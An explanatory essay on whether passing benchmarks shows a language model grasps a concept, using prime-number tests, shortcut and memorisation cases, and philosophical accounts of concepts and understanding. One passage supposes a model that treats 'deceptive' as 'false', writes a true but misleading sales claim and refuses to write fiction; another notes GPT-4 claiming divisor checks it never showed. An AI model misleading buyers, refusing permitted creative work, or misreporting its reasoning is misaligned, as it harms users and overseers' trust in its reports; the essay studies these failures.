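# When passing a test does not show that a language model understands a concept

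## What a test of a concept is meant to show

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that developers first train the program on a vast amount of writing, adjusting billions of numerical settings so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Further training, much of it on people's choices between alternative replies, teaches it to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Researchers usually test what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the percentage it gets right.

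Some benchmarks cover a whole subject, while others test a single concept. A *concept* is a way of sorting and reasoning about things, such as "prime number" or "false belief", that applies to new cases. For example, a child who has the concept "prime number" can tell whether a number is prime even if no teacher has ever shown it to her. This ability to handle new cases matters most because a test contains only a few dozen or a few thousand cases, and its makers want to conclude something about all the others.

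People often ask the broader question of whether the model understands. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* framed an interview with Mitchell around whether a model that answers a question is reasoning as people do or producing text that looks like reasoning. Some striking successes were not in dispute. The interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, brought up the unit distance problem, an old question of Paul Erdős's that an AI model had recently solved. When he asked what would count as evidence of understanding, Mitchell replied that the word has many meanings, and that a philosopher speaking at her institute had broken it down into 25 types. It is easier to work with the narrower question of what produced a model's correct answers on a particular test.

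### Ten numbers

Suppose a tester asks a model which of ten numbers are prime. A prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. The model answers yes to 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 and no to 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, so it scores ten out of ten.

A model could answer all ten questions about prime numbers correctly in any of three ways. It might sort numbers by their divisors. It might only sort odd from even, since every number that got a yes is odd and every number that got a no is even. Or it might have stored a list from its training text, such as the primes below 100, and answer yes to any number on it. The ten answers don't favour any of these explanations over the others, but two more questions do.

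| Number | "Prime" | "Odd" | Recalled list of primes below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten on the test | all correct | all correct | all correct |
| 9 | no | yes | no |
| 10,007 | yes | yes | no |

The number 9 parts "prime" from "odd", because 9 is odd and 3 divides it. It does nothing to part "prime" from the list, since 9 isn't on the list either. For that the tester needs a prime too large for the list, and 10,007 is one. (A real model may have absorbed much longer lists, so a real tester would reach for a much larger prime.)

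Each of these candidates is an *account*, a hypothesis about what produces a model's answers to questions about a concept. *Rival accounts* are accounts of the same answers that cannot all be true. The *intended concept* is the one the test is meant to measure, in this case "prime". A *separating test* is one on which rival accounts predict different answers. The original ten numbers do not separate these three accounts, but a test that adds 9 and 10,007 does.

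The test separates these three rivals, but it would not catch a model that tries only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors and calls everything else prime. That model gets all twelve numbers right and makes its first mistake at 121, which is 11 times 11. So a test separates the rivals somebody has thought of. Whether there are always more rivals is a harder problem, which philosophers call underdetermination. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases a method for judging AI systems on this problem: very different systems can give the same outputs, so the outputs alone do not establish that a system has the ability in question.

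### Four kinds of account

A model may score well on a test of a concept for four main reasons. It may apply the intended concept, apply a different concept that gives the same answers on the test, rely on a collection of shortcuts, or recall the answers.

"Odd" is a toy example of a different concept, but something similar has happened in practice. Around New Year 2025, Rahman (2025), in *Large Language Models in Numberland*, gave five chatbots 25 numbers to check. Some were Mersenne primes, which are primes of the form 2ᵖ − 1, such as 2¹³ − 1 and 2³¹ − 1. The chatbots often failed on other large primes, but they recognised the Mersenne primes regardless of size. They also tended to label 2²⁷ − 1 and 2²⁹ − 1 as prime, although neither is. Having the form 2ᵖ − 1 coincides with being prime in the famous cases, but not in these two. Recall could also explain the successes, but it would not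 explain the errors on its own, because a memorised list of Mersenne primes would not contain 2²⁷ − 1.

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the test items through a feature that has nothing to do with the intended concept. If the tester had put the five primes first, answering "yes" to the first five items would have been a shortcut. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe a well-known case in which BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a benchmark that presents an argument and asks which of two statements is consistent with it. A research group then noticed that the presence of words such as "not" helped predict the right choice. When the group altered the data so that those words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

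Researchers can look for shortcuts by removing something the task seems to need. *PragMatch* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Chi and colleagues removed the images from questions about diagrams, and models that read both images and text still scored above chance. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about a similar result and attributed it to an accidental association between the wording of the questions and the correct answers.

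Even a control like that needs careful interpretation. Models can also beat chance on multiple-choice questions when they see only the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the other three do not degrade, infer that the missing question was about recycling, and answer that. The score is the same either way, although the first method is a shortcut and the second comes close to what the test-makers wanted.

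Recall needs no rule for sorting. *Jagged Intelligence* reports that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training stopped in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in its training text. In a write-up of a 2025 lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell borrows Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for a looser form of recall, in which a model that never saw the exact question fills in the answer from similar ones. Approximate retrieval makes the border between recall and ability less clear than the list of four suggests. A table of memorised sums plainly isn't an ability to add, but a system that can adapt what it has stored to answer almost any new sum is harder to classify.

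### A real test on prime numbers

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley ran a larger test similar to the ten-number example. They compared how well the March and June versions of GPT-4 recognised primes, among other tasks. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that in the first results, the March version got 97.6 percent right and the June version 2.4 percent. The model seemed to have lost the ability to recognise primes in three months.

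All 500 numbers on the test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and also ran the test on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They interpreted this as a change in the model's default guess, not in its ability, which had been very low to begin with. They also examined the March version's written working. For 19,997, it listed every prime up to 139 as a possible divisor and then stated that none of them divides the number, without showing any division.

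In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) then revised their original test to use 500 primes and 500 composites drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. The June version called 98.7 percent of the numbers composite and so scored 51.1 percent, while the March version scored 84.0 percent. The team read eight of the March version's worked answers, judged the logic mostly sound, and found seven of the eight conclusions correct. The March version's results seem to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor.

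The choice of composites explains much of the difference. About two thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that rejects those and calls every other number prime gets all 500 primes right and about 337 of the 500 composites, which comes to 84 percent. This matches the March score, but the match may well be a coincidence and does not prove that GPT-4 used the rule. Its written steps mention many more divisors than 2 and 5, and on 4,323 it tried 3 but got the division wrong. The match does show that a model could score 84 percent on this test with either such a rule or a fairly reliable grasp of "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor had multiplied pairs of primes and thrown out every product with a factor below 30, so that checking the last digit would not help. The March version did badly on their test, which was the separating test.

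### Performance and competence

A test score can also understate a system's ability. *Performance* is what a system does on a given test under given conditions. *Competence* is the underlying ability that the test is meant to reveal. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with one student who cheats and passes without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. In the Quanta interview, Mitchell gives similar examples of a student who has memorised a textbook problem and its solution but is lost when the problem changes slightly, and a student who could solve the problem but freezes.

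A language model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the concept. In the prime-number study, the March version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, tended to write "No" before its reasoning. When asked whether 17,077 is prime, it correctly concluded that it is, but its answer was marked wrong because of the initial "No". This version scored 49.6 percent, while the June version, which put its reasoning first, scored 76.2 percent. Giving the answer after the reasoning is an *auxiliary demand*, something a test requires besides the concept.

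Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to models almost entirely in one direction, explaining away successes and taking failures at face value. The complaint is fair, and it is as much a problem for sceptics as the shortcut cases are for enthusiasts. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), states that passing a single test does not establish that a capacity is present, and that failing one does not prove that it is absent.

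### What people use a score for

Test scores matter because people use them to predict what a model will do on cases nobody tested, and so to decide how much to trust it and how closely to supervise it. These predictions can be poor. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the reply they prefer. It found that the model with the higher puzzle score was not necessarily the one people preferred. This is weak evidence by itself, because people's preferences don't directly measure ability. Still, anyone who treats a puzzle score as a measure of general intelligence should have expected the two to agree more closely.

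Whether a model understands a concept matters more when the concept appears in an instruction. Developers train models to be honest and harmless, and they may tell a model not to deceive anyone. Suppose the model classifies statements as deceptive when they are false. On a test of plain lies and plain truths, that rule gives the same answers as the intended concept, which has to do with leading someone into a false belief. But if a user asks for help selling a car that nobody has ever bought, the model could write "No buyer has ever complained about it" without breaking its instruction as it understands it, because the sentence is true. The same model might refuse to write a short story, since stories are full of false statements. A perfect score on the plain cases would not have revealed either problem.

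Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that people already define some harmful behaviour by what a model intends, and explain its outputs by what it believes, without a systematic way to check whether such words apply. They propose inferring a single number from the model's outputs, treating it as a degree of belief, and checking whether it lets an observer predict the model's responses to new prompts. They found this description useful for highly capable models. Their result concerns having beliefs, which is different from having the *concept* of belief (a cat may well have beliefs without having that concept). But unlike the primes-only test, their check requires the description to hold up on prompts that played no part in producing it.

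## What counts as grasping a concept

A tester who knows exactly how a model produced its answers may still be unable to say whether it understands. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, show why with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP finds the time in a table of past measurements and reads off the distance. EQUATION calculates the distance with the formula d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, so on one test EQUATION scores 76 percent and LOOK-UP scores 83 percent. Two scientists agree on all of this. One thinks understanding consists in scoring well, and ranks LOOK-UP higher. The other thinks a score is only indirect evidence of what is inside a program, and ranks EQUATION higher because it contains the relation between time and distance.

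The two scientists disagree about what the word "understand" should require. Another test won't resolve their disagreement, since both know how the programs work and could predict the result, and evidence can settle only what is going on inside a system. Arguments do bear on the question, because a proposed standard may conflict with clear cases or be useless for the purpose at hand.

People often treat the two disputes as one. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey that asked 480 language-technology researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 51 percent agreed. The survey recorded the same answer whether a researcher disagreed because she expected such models to stay unreliable or because she thought no amount of skill with text would count as understanding. Later models could prove the first view wrong, but they could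 not change the mind of someone who held the second.

### Same answers or same computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace a long-running disagreement to this kind of confusion. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel from what they do. A researcher who credits a model with it may be making any of three claims:

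1. The model gives the same answers as people. Shown the same action, it attributes the same mental state.
2. The model also gets from the action to the mental state by the same computation as people.
3. That shared computation is theory-like. It uses a general model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and runs it backwards from an action to its likely cause.

Each claim implies the ones before it. Suppose a woman stops at her front door and pats her pockets. An observer using the theory-like computation infers that she thinks she has forgotten her keys, because people who think that tend to pat their pockets. Psychologists disagree about whether people reason this way. An observer might instead imagine being in the woman's place, or link the patting directly to worry about keys. If people do either of these and a model does the same, the second claim is true of the model and the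 third is false.

The first two claims correspond to two standards for having a concept. A model meets the *behaviour-matching* standard if its answers match those of people who have the concept. It meets the *computation-matching* standard only if it reaches its answers the way people do. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with multiplication. Someone who asks whether a model has learned to multiply may only want to know whether it gives the same products as people, in which case a stored table of products is enough. The table isn't enough if they want to know whether the model has learned the procedure people use.

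Their other example is the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. If it reaches for its own forehead rather than the reflection, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. Now suppose an engineer builds a robot whose only rule is to raise an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot passes, but this shows neither that it recognises itself nor that the test is no good for children. The test may work well on children, who have not been given that rule, and still be worthless for this robot.

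Hu and colleagues use the distinction between matching human behaviour and matching human computation to explain why the literature on models is so divided. Most studies that credit models with theory of mind compare their answers with people's. Most studies that deny it change the test items slightly, find that the models get them wrong, and conclude that the computation isn't the human one. Both findings can be true. The explanation seems right as far as it goes, but a model that fails a changed item also fails to match people's behaviour, since people would get the item right. So part of the disagreement is over which items count when comparing a model's behaviour with ours, because a model can match people on the published items and not on the altered ones.

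Computation-matching is hard to apply because people don't have just one way of doing things. As Hu and colleagues note, people sometimes multiply from a memorized table too. Most adults recall 7 × 8 but work out 47 × 86. Something similar may hold for language. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* that the brain's language system gives only a shallow understanding, based on how people use words. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. On their hypothesis, deep understanding happens when the language system passes information to other regions, which build models of the minds, objects and places described. People don't always do this, and someone half-listening to a spouse's complaints may get by on shallow understanding. Anyone who requires a model to compute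 as people do should therefore say which of these computations they mean and how close the resemblance has to be.

### Words and the world

Philosophers have mostly asked what it takes for a person to have a concept, and their answers set different requirements for a model. Jerry Fodor thought that concepts depend on a link to the world, so that having the concept "dog" means having a mental symbol that dogs reliably trigger. A fox at dusk may trigger it too. Fodor counts this as a mistake because foxes would not trigger the symbol if dogs didn't, whereas dogs would still trigger it if foxes never did.

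This view is attractive because it allows people with very different beliefs to share a concept. A stargazer who thinks the stars are holes in a dome and an astronomer who thinks they are balls of hot gas disagree about what stars are. If having the concept "star" required having the right beliefs about stars, the stargazer wouldn't have it, and the two wouldn't really be disagreeing about stars.

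To grasp a concept, a model would need a suitable link between something inside it and the things its words stand for. Van Duijn and colleagues present the argument that models trained on text lack this link. They cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. In another well-known example, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages two people send along it, without ever having encountered anything the messages are about.

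*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) sharpens the worry with a thought experiment about two communities whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts, but whose languages happen to use the same words in the same statistical patterns. Training on either community's writing would produce the same model, so the statistics could not determine which world the model's words are about. This coincidence is extremely unlikely for a rich language, but the argument only requires that it be possible.

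The argument shows that word statistics alone don't determine what a word refers to, but it leaves open that a model's words refer to things because of their history. Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels certain pictures "class 949". The people who labelled its training pictures used that class for strawberries, and on a historical view this is why the label is about strawberries. Similarly, some philosophers argue that a language model can refer to Napoleon because it learned the name from people whose use of it traces back to him. Critics reply that reference also requires perception and action, or an intention to communicate. If history does matter, it can make a difference that no test of the model would reveal. Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Conversations with a different, very similar Alex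 would have left the system in exactly the same state. If it understands only the Alex it has met, no one could tell which Alex that is from its answers or its internal workings.

Fodor's account is easier to apply to the concept of a dog than to the concept of a prime number, because numbers don't cause anything. A defender therefore has to explain how a mind or a model could be linked to the property of being prime other than through reasoning about numbers.

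### Knowing what follows

Robert Brandom holds that having a concept means mastering the inferences that involve it. He contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot may be as reliable as the person, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that a thing that is red all over isn't green. A person who calls 91 prime commits herself to saying that 7 doesn't divide it, and she has to take the claim back when somebody points out that 7 × 13 is 91.

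This account is the most promising of the philosophical ones for a text-trained model, because text is full of inferences. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) argues that meaning comes from the roles concepts play in relation to one another, and that models probably capture important parts of it without any direct contact with objects. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's version of the theory, partly because it lets them leave open whether models have intentions or minds. Brandom's theory is about what speakers *ought* to infer, so they also need a source of norms, and they find one partly in training on human ratings of a model's replies.

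That last step is doubtful. Ratings push a model towards replies that people approve of. Brandom's speakers keep track of what they and others have committed themselves to and hold one another to those commitments, which is more demanding. A model that calls 91 prime at the start of a conversation and composite at the end, without withdrawing anything, isn't keeping track. A tester can check whether a given model keeps track of its commitments, so Brandom's standard at least leads to experiments.

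Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), asked for a more exact standard, a *possession condition*, which states what a thinker must do to have a particular concept. On his account, a thinker has the concept "and" if she finds it compelling to infer a conjunction from two claims ("it is raining" and "it is cold", so "it is raining and it is cold"), and to infer each claim from the conjunction. She must find these steps compelling because of their form, without deriving them from anything else.

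The last clause matters for models, since a model might accept every one of these steps in a test because it has seen similar sentences together, rather than because of their form. A tester could use invented words or unlikely pairs of claims and see whether the model still takes the step. If it does, that is good evidence that it is responding to the form. But Peacocke's condition concerns why the thinker takes the step, so two systems with the same test results could still differ on whether they meet it.

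Fodor's main objection to all such accounts was that nobody can say which inferences belong to a concept. If every inference belongs to it, two people who disagree about anything to do with dogs have different concepts of "dog". If only some do, we need a way to tell which ones, and that is hard to find except for logical words like "and". Another puzzle is that the finite set of inferences a person has made always fits more than one rule, as Saul Kripke illustrated with his invented operation "quus".

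Tyler Burge found a further problem with requiring correct inferences for having a concept. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), he described a man who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it. One day the man tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor says this can't be right, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. The man gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Burge argued that the man had a false belief *about arthritis*. He had the concept all along, although he only partly understood it, because he used the word as a member of a community and accepted correction from its experts.

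So a wrong answer, even to a basic question about what a concept covers, doesn't prove that the concept is missing. Burge's example is also a problem for behaviour-matching, which compares a model with people who have the concept, because the man with the sore thigh has the concept and still answers wrongly. In practice, testers can compare models with people who understand the concept well, but that is a stricter standard than having the concept.

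It is less clear that a model that makes a similar mistake should also be credited with the concept. The man's mistake counts as a mistake about arthritis partly because he defers to people who know better. A model that accepts every correction, sound or unsound, isn't deferring to experts, though one that accepts the doctor's correction and resists a false one comes closer to doing so.

Burge's case also counts against treating understanding as all or nothing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises researchers who infer from a few failures that a model lacks an ability altogether, since people also have such abilities to different degrees. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes that these systems often have real but "fractured" understanding, meaning that they grasp regularities in separate pieces that rarely combine into something fully general.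 For example, a model could reason well about primes below 1,000 and badly about larger ones. Describing its understanding this way is more useful than saying only that it does or doesn't understand primes, provided somebody has found out where its reasoning starts to fail.

### A passing grade

In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) hold that if two agents would answer every question equally well, there is no deeper fact about which of them understands. They therefore see little point in debating whether understanding requires an internal model of the world. They follow the pragmatist Charles Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing is our idea of its practical effects.

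Their definition begins with a *scope*, a set of questions together with the probability of drawing each one. A marker scores every answer from 0 to 1 and gives 0 only to ridiculous answers. "I don't know" may score badly or well, depending on the question. An agent understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

- Its average score over the whole scope reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7.
- Its chance of giving a ridiculous answer stays below a very small limit, such as one in 1,000.

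The second condition considers how wrong an answer is, which exam scores don't measure. If a student gets nine sums in ten right but says on the tenth that 2 + 2 is a fish, a teacher would have reason to doubt that the student understands addition, despite the high score. The definition still allows for ordinary mistakes, as Burge would want.

Nobody can ask every question in a large scope, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham work out what a random sample can establish. A fairly small sample is enough to estimate an average score. If an agent averages 0.9 on 100 random questions, its true average is very likely above 0.81, well above a passing grade of 0.7. Ruling out rare ridiculous answers takes many more questions. An agent that gives ridiculous answers at a rate r has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of answering n random questions without giving one. For r = 0.003 and n = 1,000, that chance is about 5 percent.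 So 1,000 answers with no ridiculous ones rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above roughly 0.3 percent.

That isn't strict enough for their purposes. For an agent to have a 95 percent chance of getting through a 100-question exam without a ridiculous answer, its rate of ridiculous answers can be at most about one in 2,000. Establishing that rate takes nearly 6,000 questions with no ridiculous answers. Three in 10,000 would not settle whether the rate is low enough. As a rule of thumb, Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 1,000 questions to measure the average and 10,000 to measure ridiculous answers. If a person marks each answer for ten dollars, the larger test costs $100,000.

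Explanations can reduce the number of questions a tester needs to ask. If an agent shows the procedure it uses to multiply, and the procedure is sound, the tester can credit it with all the multiplication questions. Suppose the scope is half multiplication and half literature. The tester can then spend every remaining question on literature, and in the paper's example each one is worth as much as four random questions for estimating the average score, or about two for estimating how often the agent gives ridiculous answers. The explanation has to be a definite procedure, such as a piece of code, an equation or a lookup table, and not just a convincing paragraph.

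Asking fewer questions in this way depends on two assumptions, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham state explicitly. The agent must have used the procedure it offered, and it must be able to use that procedure reliably on the other questions. The first assumption concerns what produced the answer, and it can fail badly, as when GPT-4 listed possible divisors for 19,997 without showing any division. A tester who wants to rely on answers alone can still do so, but needs to ask the full sample of questions.

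A more basic limit is that the result depends on the scope and on how often each question comes up in it. A shortcut that fails on one question in 10,000 would meet both conditions and count as understanding. Leyton-Brown and Shoham could accept this, since such a shortcut is good enough for nearly every use within the scope, but it would be a poor guide to what happens when the questions change. They concluded in 2024 that the models of the time did not understand any non-trivial domain, though their definition allows a later model to pass.

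### The room and the table

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is a famous thought experiment against the idea that good answers are enough to show understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese. He follows a rulebook for matching symbols to symbols, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, since the man does it without understanding any Chinese. The best-known reply is that the whole system of man, book and room understands, even though the man alone doesn't. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, objects that this reply doesn't define understanding or provide a way to measure it, and looks instead at what the rulebook must contain. People could ask the room to add any two numbers. There are infinitely many sums, so a finite book can't list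 all the answers and must contain a method of adding.

Ned Block's machine has a book of the kind Choi rules out, a plain list. It gets away with this because the conversation has a time limit. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, aimed the example at the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever. His argument goes as follows:

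1. If the capacity to reply sensibly is enough for intelligence, then any machine that has the capacity is intelligent.
2. There are only finitely many things a person can type in an hour.
3. So a big enough team could, in principle, list every hour-long conversation in which one party talks sensibly. Block suggests that the team write that party's lines as his Aunt Bertha would.
4. A simple machine could use the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.
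5. This machine can reply sensibly for an hour to anything the judge types.
6. But the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".
7. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The argument depends mostly on step 6. Block supports it with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and plays well against both. Jones does this by copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Nobody who learned this would still think Jones was a genius. In the same way, if the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block accepts that a machine made by people could be intelligent. If engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be its own.

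The obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block considers an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one entry per atom, the list could not cover every six-sentence conversation. In a second version, Block suggests storing only one reply to each of the judge's remarks, which reduces the total to about 10⁷⁵⁰, still far more than the number of atoms.

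Block replied that he needed only a logically possible machine, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Even an imaginary counterexample would refute such a claim, just as a possible four-sided triangle would refute the claim that a triangle is a figure with three sides. Someone might repair the claim about intelligence by adding that an intelligent system must avoid such an explosion in size. Block welcomed this because the size of the list is a fact about how the machine produces its replies, so anyone who makes this repair accepts his conclusion that intelligence depends on more than the replies themselves.

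As a reply about definitions, this seems to me hard to fault.

 

A tester, however, wants to know what a pass shows about a real machine, not how to define intelligence. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) tries to reconcile the two sides on this basis. Passing a conversation test doesn't logically prove intelligence, but it can amount to a statistical proof under weak assumptions about what anyone could physically build. Shieber argues that the difference between the two kinds of proof has no practical importance.

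McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, attacks step 6 instead. He supposes that scientists have written a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure then works out that program's reply to every possible input and stores the results in a table. No programmer thought up the replies, so they don't reproduce anyone's cleverness. The table is the original program in a form that runs faster and lasts only an hour, and McDermott sees no reason to deny it whatever intelligence the original had. This weakens the toaster comparison, but it doesn't save the view that only replies matter, because McDermott's case for the table depends on how the table was made.

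Block's argument therefore still supports the modest conclusion that the same replies can have different sources and that the source can matter. It doesn't support computation-matching. Block himself imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only one of many ways to produce replies. Beckmann and Queloz's account, which ties understanding to mechanisms inside a model, can also allow for mechanisms that aren't human.

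The reply that a stored list of answers would be too large also holds, but only for questions that nobody could have prepared for. A table of answers to a published test of 1,000 numbers would fit on a few sheets of paper. The more freely a tester can choose new questions, the less a stored list can explain the answers.

Showing that a system isn't using a memorised list doesn't show that it has the intended concept. Choi distinguishes memorising from knowing by how a system's description grows. A system memorises if it needs a longer description for every new answer, and knows if a description of fixed length yields correct answers without limit. By this test, Block's table memorises, because each new answer needs another entry. But a short description is evidence only against recall. The system could still be using a short but wrong rule, such as "odd numbers are prime".

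### One answer, two verdicts

Suppose someone asks a language model how far a stone falls in three seconds, and it replies, "About 44 metres, because d = ½gt²." Researchers then look inside the model and find that it recalled the 44 from a worked example in its training text. It also recalled the formula but did not use it to produce the number.

The reply passes by behaviour-matching, since a good physics student would write the same thing, but it fails by computation-matching if the student worked the number out. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's tester would accept the number, but she would be wrong to take the formula as evidence that the model can answer for every other time, because the model didn't use it. The researchers' discovery doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the answer to that question. But if the next question is about 3.7 seconds and the model has no stored example to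 draw on, it may get the distance wrong and so fail by behaviour-matching as well.

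## When the same answers fit more than one concept

A model that recalls "44 metres" and a model that calculates it agree about a fall of three seconds and may disagree about a fall of 3.7. Other accounts agree for much longer, and some never part at all. *Underdetermination* is the condition in which the evidence fits two or more rival accounts equally well. When the evidence is a model's answers, the accounts are tied if they predict the same answer to every question asked. A tie can reach three distances:

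- The accounts agree on the test that somebody ran, but not on some other test they could have run. "Prime" and "odd" agreed on the ten numbers in the opening example, until the tester added 9.
- The accounts agree on every test that anyone could in practice run and mark. Suppose two rules for recognising primes disagree only about some numbers of a trillion digits. A tester could describe such a number with a short formula, but if no computer can work out whether it is prime, she doesn't know which answer to expect from a model that has the concept.
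- The accounts agree on every possible input. One program multiplies by repeated addition and another multiplies column by column, and they always give the same product. Only evidence from inside the programs could tell them apart.

If two programs give the same answers on every possible input, someone who accepts behaviour-matching has no problem, since both programs then have whatever concept either has, but for someone who insists on computation-matching this is the worst case. Such ties can arise more easily than one might expect, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A rule that differs from addition only for numbers too long to fit would agree with addition on every input the model could receive.

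### Noise and vague questions

An unreliable model poses a different problem. If a model calls 91 prime on six tries out of ten, another hundred tries will give a better estimate of how often it does so. But repeating the original ten numbers a hundred times would never show whether a model is using "prime" or "odd", because both concepts give the same answers for those numbers.

Vague wording is also a different problem, and a clearer question solves it. "Is 40 a large number?" has no settled answer until somebody explains what the number is for. The ten questions about primes were already clear, and each had one right answer.

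In *SILICA*, Xu and Guan (2026) built puzzles in which a computer can list every possibility that fits the evidence, and so determine whether the evidence settles a question. One puzzle starts with 256 possible miniature languages, which differ in eight yes-or-no features of vocabulary and grammar. A stated rule cuts these to 128, and three dictionary entries cut them to 16. In all 16, "helu" means "fox", so the evidence settles that word's meaning even though it doesn't settle which language is the real one. But eight of the 16 put the subject first and eight put the verb first, so the right reply to a question about word order is that the evidence leaves it open, rather than one of the two answers given with low confidence.

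Underdetermination always concerns a particular question and a particular set of candidates. Some models are poor at noticing it. Xu and Guan found that several Qwen2.5 models required to reply without written reasoning were about as likely to answer when the evidence didn't settle the question as when it did. A much larger model that could write out its reasoning did better, but it completely solved only 11 of 192 groups of linked puzzles.

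### How many sortings fit a perfect score

Suppose a concept sorts M items into yes and no, and a model correctly answers a test on N of them. Each of the M − N untested items could still be a yes or a no, so 2^(M−N) ways of sorting all the items fit the perfect score. With 20 items and 10 tested, that is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 ways, and only one of them is the intended concept.

Each question about a new item halves the number of ways to sort items into those that fit the concept and those that don't, but that number can start out very large. For the whole numbers from 1 to 100, ten correct answers leave 2⁹⁰ possible sortings, more than 10²⁷. If the concept sorts all whole numbers, infinitely many sortings remain however long the test is.

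Of the 1,024 sortings, the eleventh item is a yes in 512 and a no in the other 512. If all the sortings were equally likely to begin with, we could learn nothing about the eleventh answer from ten correct ones. A section of an online AI textbook, *7.6 Limitations*, concludes that nobody can learn from data alone. A learner also needs a bias, meaning a preference for some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Since people and machines do learn, the sortings can't all be equally likely.

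The count proves that rival sortings exist, but it gives no reason to believe in any of them. To draw conclusions about untested items, a tester needs reasons to prefer some sortings to others. Philosophers have looked for such reasons for decades, mostly in work about people.

### Plus, quus, grue and gavagai

The best-known version of the problem comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

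- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus. The choice of 57 doesn't matter, because everyone has done only finitely many sums, and the sceptic can always set the limit above the largest number in them.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* emphasises, he also grants that the woman remembers her past perfectly and never miscalculates. He wants to know which fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. She may say that she learned a general method of counting out two heaps and then counting them together. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count", since she has also counted only finitely many heaps. He argues that if no fact about her past settles what she meant, no fact about her present settles what she means now.

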